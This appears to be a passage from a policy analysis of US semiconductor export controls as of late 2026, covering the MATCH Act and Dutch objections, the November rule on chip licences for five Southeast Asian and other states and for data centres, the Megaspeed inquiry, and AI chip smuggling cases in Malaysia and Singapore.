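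The United States made this bargain more explicit in December 2024. It extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted tools from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that had comparable controls or were expected to adopt them. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list. At the same time, it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory from South Korean factories.

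The exemption works much like the section 5(k) benefits of the 1980s, except that the reward is Washington's promise to let the Netherlands and Japan control their own exports, rather than easier access to American goods. That promise is very valuable to a government that objects to extraterritorial control, but only as long as Washington keeps it.

### Servicing and older machines

The allied controls still differ from the American ones in two important ways. First, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron may service them, even machines their governments would no longer let them sell today.

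Both companies keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without servicing.

That forecast may be too confident. Many of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally by the foreign companies or their subcontractors, and could keep working for the factories after those companies left. Parts are a harder problem. For example, an immersion machine periodically needs a new laser, which normally comes from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply one instead. Nobody knows how long a factory could keep its machines running this way, or how many usable chips they would produce.

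The second difference concerns older DUV machines. A factory without EUV can make finer patterns on an immersion DUV machine by printing the same layer of a chip several times, which is called multi-patterning. This is slow and wastes more chips. But *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the consultancy Capstone, argues that state support lets SMIC, China's leading foundry, accept the cost, and that China can make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. If so, sales of older machines matter more than their age suggests.

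### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close both gaps. Its Senate sponsors included Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) gives the aim as keeping China from getting "chokepoint" tools, which it cannot yet build itself.

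After the bill became law, American agencies would have 60 days to list the tools and factories it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the supplier states, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to sales and servicing by those states' companies. In practice, this would end the exemption for any government that did not match the American rules.

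ChinaTalk adds that the bill would write the main American controls on chipmaking tools into law, so a president could not trade them away in talks with Beijing. The bill would cover all of China's advanced chip factories and name SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Reuters reported that sponsors had scaled the bill back under pressure but kept a countrywide limit on immersion machines. The limit would stop sales even to Chinese factories that make ordinary chips.

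The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three, while conservative groups including Heritage Action lobbied for them. Stanciuc writes that support then grew because of press reports linking Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. The Netherlands had no part in this reported link, just as Norway had none in the trade deficit that made Congress so angry with Toshiba in 1987.

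On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill, whose text was due within days. As of 5 December, Congress had not voted on the bill.

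The Dutch government was preparing for the bill to pass while trying to stop it. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had lobbied in Washington in June. On 26 November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Members of parliament then wrote to Congress, and *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten also decided to appeal to Congress directly. Norway's prime minister had made sure her case reached Congress in 1987, but she was promising a stricter law, while Jetten was asking Congress not to interfere with Dutch law.

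### The suppliers' objections

ASML's most obvious objection is the loss of business. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, which would probably be most of what it sells in China. Sjoerdsma thinks the company might be unable to do business there at all. But China's share of ASML's revenue should fall from nearly a third in 2025 to about a fifth in 2026, and the company's quarterly profit has more than doubled in a year because of demand for AI chips elsewhere. ASML could survive the loss, although the AI boom may not last and its Chinese customers might stay away, as Caterpillar's Soviet customers did after the pipeline dispute.

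Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that a ban would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. The Dutch parliament similarly warned that Washington might undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Dassen's argument is weakest for the lithography machines that ASML itself makes. China has no good replacement for them, and losing them might set back its advanced chipmaking for years. It also has a strong reason to develop its own whether or not the bill passes, since it has been unable to buy the best ones for years. The argument is more convincing for etching and deposition tools. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese versions of these are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a ban could cause Tokyo Electron to permanently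 lose its customers in China to local rivals.

Both sides complain of unequal burdens. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have had to give up work in China that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do, and the bill's supporters say that allied governments have had years to correct this. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also describes a disadvantage for American producers. The Dutch and Japanese could answer that the United States chose to act first, and that equal rules would not burden every company equally. For example, a countrywide limit on immersion machines would fall almost entirely on ASML, because no American company makes them.

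The Dutch government's main objection is about who decides on export controls. Its foreign ministry told reporters in November that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

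ChinaTalk compares the dispute with the 1982 pipeline ban but argues that the American case is better this time. Washington has been negotiating for years instead of surprising its allies, and the bill would give them another 150 days. Western Europe wanted Soviet gas for its energy security, whereas the chip controls threaten only the profits of particular companies. ChinaTalk also says that the Netherlands and Japan have quietly let the United States use the foreign direct product rule to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through other countries. This last point does not show much, because a government can welcome American help against smugglers in a third country and still refuse to let Washington license exports from its own factories.

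China could also punish the suppliers. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In July 2026 Beijing called the American bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese regulations issued on 7 April allow countermeasures against foreign laws that unlawfully apply outside their own countries, so China might penalize a company for obeying Washington.

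ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress might limit the retaliation, because the president could tell Beijing that he had no choice. A law would help the Dutch less. If they matched the American controls within the 150 days, China could treat the decision as theirs. If they refused and Washington imposed its own rule, they could blame the Americans but would lose control over ASML's exports. Their best hope of avoiding both outcomes was to persuade Congress to drop the bill.

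## Pressure on the states that pass on AI chips or host data centres

A chip can be exported legally from a Taiwanese factory and still be used by a Chinese company that could not have bought it. Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could normally buy AI chips without an American licence and rent them to Chinese companies. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to any data centre in the world that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It also threatened penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. A year earlier, it had let two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy tens of thousands of chips if they met security conditions.

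### Smuggled, bought and rented chips

A Chinese company can get computing power through a third state in three main ways. One is smuggling. A trader in Malaysia might order servers for a local data centre, keep them for a few weeks and then ship them to China under a vague description. The Khan network moved centrifuge parts through Dubai in much the same way. Customs officers have some chance of stopping chip smuggling, because the chips have to leave the country.

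The company can also buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. A subsidiary in Singapore could order them in its own name and install them in a Malaysian data centre without lying about their destination, and a customs officer would see an ordinary import. The only clue is the subsidiary's ownership, so the seller has to find out who ultimately controls its customer.

The company can also rent someone else's chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between Nscale, a British data centre company, and Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring used the chips in Nscale's data centre in Norway and provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. When Nscale applied to sell shares in the United States, its filings did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring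 only as a significant customer. Norway, a supplier state in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, was a host state in this deal, which involved no Norwegian export.

American controls did not bar this kind of rental. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover computing power provided over a network. The regulations apply to exports, and a customer who logs in from Beijing receives no hardware and does not need to download any controlled software.

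| Route | Where the chips end up | Who is best placed to notice | Main American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled re-export | China | Customs officers in the transit state | Licences for risky destinations |
| Purchase by a subsidiary | The host state, under Chinese ownership | The seller | Licences based on the location of the parent company's headquarters |
| Remote access | The host state, under someone else's ownership | The data centre operator | Licences based on who uses the data centre |

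### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit how many chips could reach third states. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Taiwan, could have kept buying fairly freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred. The rule would have limited most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027. Data centre companies that met security conditions could have applied for separate allowances.

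A limit of this kind is useful to a controlling state that knows little about the customers. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, smugglers cannot divert more than 50,000, however careless its customs officers are. But the limit also applied to countries that nobody suspected of much diversion, such as Poland and Switzerland.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American chip industry, complained that the administration had written the rule in its final days without formally consulting companies (SIA 2025). It also rejected BIS's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. Its members had sales to lose, but the second objection seems fair because the rule required licences worldwide.

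In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that both foreign governments and the industry had protested. BIS promised a replacement but did not fully settle what it would be, and for the next 18 months companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

The uncertainty affected purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. From 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the buyer was in Singapore. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule later made this requirement part of a new worldwide one. When the Bureau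 stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether they could sell to these subsidiaries without a licence.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the headquarters test predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Before the guidance came out, some exporters may have sincerely misread the rules, and others may have taken advantage of the confusion. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, at least until further notice. It also did nothing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips instead of buying them.

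### Licences for five countries

The replacement rule finally appeared in mid-November 2026. BIS has to administer it, but a BIS press release describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, although companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and replaces it with a list of countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it chose these countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security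 adviser. The list resembles the category of "Destinations of Diversion Concern" that BIS proposed in 2007 but never created.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the licence if the exporter reports the shipment. A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft could therefore receive chips that a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for. BIS can fine or prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, so the exclusion makes some sense for managing risk. It also gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in five growing markets, and a local company with an honest record gets no benefit from it.

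The licence requirement deals mainly with smuggling. An official can now ask who the buyer is before a server leaves for Kuala Lumpur. Previously, the exporter decided alone whether to ship. The official will still depend on what the applicant says, as officials did with Toshiba Machine's licence applications. A new company with a plausible business plan could be a real data centre operator or a front, and its paperwork might look the same either way.

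### Licences for data centres

The rule's second control applies worldwide, including in Norway. BIS had said that renting out computing power was not an export, so the new control covers the delivery and use of the chips instead. If a Norwegian operator orders several thousand chips and the supplier knows that the operator plans to rent most of them to a Chinese company, the supplier needs a licence. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to ask.

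If an operator finds its first Chinese customer two years after the chips arrive, the operator itself needs a licence before it can provide the service. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials decide applications case by case.

All this applies only above 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator has to count its data centres together if it links them to share work and copy data as one system. Putting American chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because it lacks the exception that American rules often make for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

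The United States claims far-reaching authority over the operator, which now needs Washington's permission to take on a customer even if it bought its chips legally years ago and has no American owner. The European Community objected to a similar claim over European companies in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The United States can make a better case this time, because it cites national security and the chips are products of American technology. But Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deals open to dispute, and European operators could well challenge them.

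The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product a user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat than other uses of AI. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. It also makes the control harder to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos and later train a language model. An operator would have to know what its customers were running as well as who they were, and many customers regard their workloads as confidential.

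### How many chips the threshold represents

TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of the work in training or running a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

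Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can perform about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It can handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same score. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 is in the most tightly controlled category, which also includes some slower chips.

The number of chips at the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip.

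| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so fewer than three racks are enough to reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold, so Nscale would need a licence to keep providing them unless an exemption applied.

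The threshold is low for a big data centre but still allows useful work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A company renting 760 of these chips could do the same training in about five months. V3 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and the leading ones need far more computing power.

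A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every one. This would be of limited use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and distance slows that exchange. It would work much better for running a finished model for millions of users, since each data centre can answer requests independently. So the control is probably better at preventing large training runs than at preventing the use of Chinese models, although BIS wants to restrict both.

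### Threats against lax governments

Washington had usually put this kind of pressure on governments privately or through their companies, but in the November rule it makes the threat openly. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the rule says it may restrict their exports to the United States, require licences for more of the chips they buy, or give them a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily cut them off from American exports.

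Import restrictions would be the penalty that hurt a country like Malaysia most, because its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, or more than $50 billion. They would also hurt companies that have nothing to do with data centres. If they covered chips packaged in Malaysia, they would hurt American chipmakers too, including Intel. Putting a single data centre company on the Entity List would be much easier, and the US government did this to several within a week.

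The published summary of the rule does not define what it means to tolerate evasion. State Department officials wanted the same vagueness in 1987. Vagueness keeps governments cautious, but it also leaves a willing government unsure how much enforcement is enough. A country that catches one shipment in five might not know whether American officials would praise or punish it. The summary also lists no reward for good enforcement, whereas the neutral countries of the 1980s could earn easier access to American technology under section 5(k).

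### The Megaspeed inquiry

The rule came out during a political scandal. American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia partner that rents out computing power, in 2024, after finding signs that it might have routed restricted chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of companies it would not sell to.

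On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List.

The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that China called the spying claims "groundless" and that Megaspeed said it had done "lawful business". Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the Entity List notice's reason for listing the seven companies, a "significant risk" that they are involved in diversion or will become so. The notice does not accuse them of diverting anything. BIS needs much less evidence to list a company than a prosecutor needs to convict one. Listing can still severely damage the seven companies' business, because BIS will presumably refuse licences to supply them. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the American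 and Singaporean investigations were both still open.

The scandal may have sped up the rule, and it made the rule harder for the industry to oppose. But companies had expected a rule on remote access for some time, and its definitions of linked data centres and recommender systems appear to have taken more than a few days to write.

### What Malaysia and Singapore did

After allegations of chip smuggling in early 2025, Malaysia used the catch-all provision of its 2010 export control law to require a permit for American AI chips leaving the country, starting that July. But nobody needs a licence to bring such chips into Malaysia, and data centres do not have to tell the government who uses them (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

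This greatly weakens the permit, since smugglers do not apply for one. Without a record of the chips that arrived, officials cannot tell whether any are missing by visiting a data centre and counting them. The permit also has no effect on chips that stay in Malaysia but are used by customers in China. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

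Nvidia's own rules required its cloud partners to give it some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. The new American threshold is much stricter for a big operator. Under Nvidia's limit, an operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, but it now needs a licence to rent those companies more than about 760.

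The Malaysian government's position changed quickly in November. On the 10th the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from another government. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. It was now checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country and, if so, whether legally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no sign of this, but that Malaysia would cooperate if Singapore or the United States asked.

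On the 18th, just before the American rule took effect, Malaysia was asking Washington what it required. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari planned to notify the country's 117 approved data centre projects once he had an official answer. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that his deputy told parliament the next day that customs and other agencies would help review past shipments. By 1 December the government had ordered all 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies on the Entity List.

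Malaysia began its checks before BIS published the rule, when press reports were circulating and new controls were widely expected. Japan likewise reopened the Toshiba investigation before Congress voted on any sanctions.

Johari then asked Washington for a list of who was buying the chips, as Malaysian officials lacked proper records, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him telling parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips".

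The request is reasonable, at least for chips that have already arrived. Nvidia and the companies that build servers know where they sent them, and BIS can demand their records, as it did with Megaspeed. From now on, BIS will also receive licence applications and reports for shipments to Malaysia. It would be odd for Washington to threaten a government for missing smugglers while withholding the information it needs to find them. Still, Washington may be reluctant to share names while it is investigating some of the companies. Malaysia could also collect much of the information itself by requiring importers to register and data centres to disclose their customers. It would lose some Chinese business by doing this, which may be one reason it has not.

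Singapore made a similar complaint on 12 November, when its authorities said that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. The US Commerce and Justice departments, however, said that officials from both countries had inspected Megaspeed's premises together in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang.

Both accounts could be true. An inspection shows whether the chips are in the building that day, but a prosecutor in Singapore would also need sales records, shipping documents and perhaps intelligence. Much of that evidence was in the United States. European prosecutors had the same problem with the Khan network. If Singapore's account is right, American officials held back evidence from a government that was already investigating, and a few days after the complaint they put the whole country on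 a list of diversion risks.

### Shipments and loans

Companies reacted faster than either government. On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported, according to Reuters in The Straits Times, that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told their customers about the halt. The report did not mention Brazil. The people who described the halt did not know whether it would last or was only a pause while Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply.

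If the report is accurate, Nvidia went further than the rule required, since the rule allows licensed shipments and American companies in those countries do not need a licence. Companies commonly overcomply when a rule is new and the penalties are severe. For a short time this is very effective against smuggling, because traders cannot divert servers they do not receive. But it treats a hospital in Bangkok the same as a front company, and it gives Southeast Asian buyers a reason to consider Chinese chips.

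Banks had pulled back even earlier, before the rule was out. In mid-November, executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that once the United States starts an investigation, "no lender will touch you". Shares in YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, fell by an eighth in less than a week, wiping out about RM5.5 billion in market value, as investors tried to guess how much of the company's business came from Megaspeed.

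Malaysia had a lot at stake, because data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, nearly 44 per cent of the total, compared with RM1.25 billion in 2021. Its government had argued with a foreign ministry for years over its export control law, but it is much harder for a government to wait when half the loans in its fastest-growing industry have stopped.

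### The Gulf approvals

BIS had required licences for AI chips going to most of the Middle East since 2023, so the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were bargaining to gain access, while Malaysia and Singapore were trying to keep the access they had always had.

President Trump visited both Gulf states in May 2025. On the day he arrived in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a data centre campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than three times Malaysia's current total. The Emirati technology group G42 would build it. The White House said that the Emirates had promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

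On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. At 60,000 TPP per chip, that is 2.1 billion TPP for each company, or 175 times the threshold in the data centre rule.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 because of its links to Chinese firms. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. These changes allowed G42 to become a licensed buyer, when it might otherwise have been put on the Entity List.

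Practical arguments favour treating the Gulf differently. BIS can set conditions for two large state-backed companies, inspect them, and withhold the next batch of chips if they break the conditions. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects with many owners and tenants, and no single company can make promises for all of them. The Gulf buyers also have a strong incentive to comply, because they want far more chips than they have received.

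But the risk of diversion does not fully explain why Washington treated the Emirates and Malaysia differently. Dubai was the Khan network's main hub, and smugglers went on using it to supply Iran for years afterwards. Malaysia's export control law of 2010 was much tougher than the Emirati law of 2007. The Emirates could also offer the United States enormous investments that Malaysia cannot match, so it is hard to tell how much of the approval for chip sales to the Emirates was a reward for good security. Washington was also licensing some chip sales to China itself, which gave Southeast Asian governments further reason to think that the rules depended partly on what each buyer could offer.

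Malaysia would also find it much harder to accept the conditions that G42 accepted, because Chinese companies are among its data centres' biggest customers. On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not agree to any condition that stopped China or other countries from investing or making chips in Malaysia.

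## Seizing AI chip shipments and checking where chips are

Customs officers can sometimes stop chips as they pass through a third country. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers seized 30 servers containing advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. After delivery, inspectors can check that the chips are still in the right building, and Congress may soon require exporters to provide such checks, perhaps through features built into the chips. However, a Chinese company can still use the chips over a network without moving them.

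### The October seizure

The servers were in the airport's free trade zone, and their papers described them as electronic components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they were being shipped from one Asian country to another. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, would not name either country while the investigation continued. Her officers had called in a Malaysian company that handled the shipment.

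The destination may well have been China, but officials have not said so. Customs said the smugglers used Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next stage of the journey, which suggests that the servers could leave the first country more easily for Malaysia than for their real destination. If so, officials in the first country may also have seen misleading paperwork.

Malaysia could act because its permit requirement of July 2025 applies to transit and transshipment as well as exports, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explains in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The Khan network had used Dubai's free zones because hardly anyone regulated them, but Malaysian officers could inspect servers in a free zone and seize them for lack of a permit.

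News reports do not say which section of Malaysian law the officers used in October. They investigated a similar case in June under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all provision, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). The directive rests on the same section and is aimed at chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction. Using a weapons provision to stop servers that were probably going to run commercial AI models is roundabout, and a defence lawyer could challenge it in court.

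The June cargo was 72 servers worth RM52.9 million, including duties and taxes. Officers detained one suspect. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs linked the same syndicate to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October cargoes add up to about RM102 million, so the other cases were probably small unless the total was well above RM100 million.

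The October cargo also carried a modest amount of computing power. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, which would make 240 in all. If they were Nvidia B200s, which would fit the price of about $400,000 a server, their combined TPP was about 8.6 million. The November 2026 rule begins to apply to data centres at 12 million, so a Chinese company could rent more computing power than this from a single foreign operator without anyone needing an American licence for the service.

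### The 917 servers

Singapore is instead prosecuting people for lying to their suppliers. Its investigation began with an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps further. By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The reported charges include fraud, money laundering and fraudulent trading, but no export offence.

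*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that three executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business, are accused of conspiring to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to others.

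In the latest charges, two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, are accused of acquiring 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions from May 2024 to February 2025. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they were the proceeds of a crime, and buying them could be money laundering. Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both companies, faces 41 charges for allegedly consenting to the purchases, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Each charge carries up to ten years in prison.

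Fraud may be easier to prove than smuggling. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants made false statements to Dell or Super Micro, and much of the evidence should be in emails and order forms. They may not have to trace every server across two or three borders, which European prosecutors found difficult with Khan's suppliers. But a fraud conviction would not necessarily establish who finally received the chips.

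None of this has been proved. The authorities have said that the servers most likely contained items under American export controls and might contain Nvidia chips. They have not publicly established where the servers went after Malaysia. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers "smuggled", which goes further than the charges.

### Chips and centrifuge parts as cargo

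The centrifuge parts that SCOPE made for the Khan network also passed through a free zone under a harmless-sounding description.

| | SCOPE's centrifuge parts | Servers seized in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About $3.4 million, in four shipments | $12.2 million, in one shipment |
| Rough value per kilogram | Probably no more than $110 | About $3,000 |
| Transport when seized | Ship | Air cargo |
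| Usable on arrival | No, other parts were missing | Yes, in a suitable data centre |

The values per kilogram are only estimates. The network bought 300 tonnes of aluminium for SCOPE's order. Even if only a tenth of it ended up in the finished parts, they would have been worth about $110 a kilogram. A server with eight advanced chips weighs roughly 140 kilograms. Even after adjusting for inflation, the servers were probably worth more than ten times as much per kilogram as the parts.

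Smugglers can therefore easily afford to send chips by air, which leaves officials much less time to act. The *BBC China* was at sea long enough for governments to arrange a diversion to Italy, whereas a crate at an airport may leave on another flight the same day. But the crate has to come off the first aircraft and wait on the ground, where customs officers have clear authority over it.

Illegal shipments of AI chips are harder to identify than shipments of centrifuge parts were, because so many identical servers travel legally. Centrifuge parts could pass for oil equipment, but an expert with the drawings could identify them, and few buyers had a lawful use for them. A customs officer who recognises an Nvidia server still does not know whether the shipment is illegal, because Malaysia's approved data centres need thousands of the same machines.

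Smugglers can also divide chips into many small shipments. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The network allegedly used false buyers and relabelled the chips as goods such as adapters. The $160 million is about 13 times the value of the October cargo, so one airport seizure does limited damage to the trade as a whole.

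Seizing a late shipment also achieves less with AI chips than with centrifuges. Libya's centrifuges were still incomplete, so the cargo on the *BBC China* was worth stopping even after three earlier shipments. Servers that have already arrived work without later shipments. American and British intelligence could watch Khan's network for years with little harm done in Libya, but investigators who let a chip network run would be letting it deliver finished computers every month.

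Still, a buyer cannot copy an advanced chip the way Pakistan copied Urenco's centrifuge. The buyer has to keep buying as its chips wear out and better ones appear, which gives customs officers more chances to stop a shipment. Frequent seizures would also make smuggled chips more expensive and deliveries less reliable.

### What an interdiction scheme for chips would need

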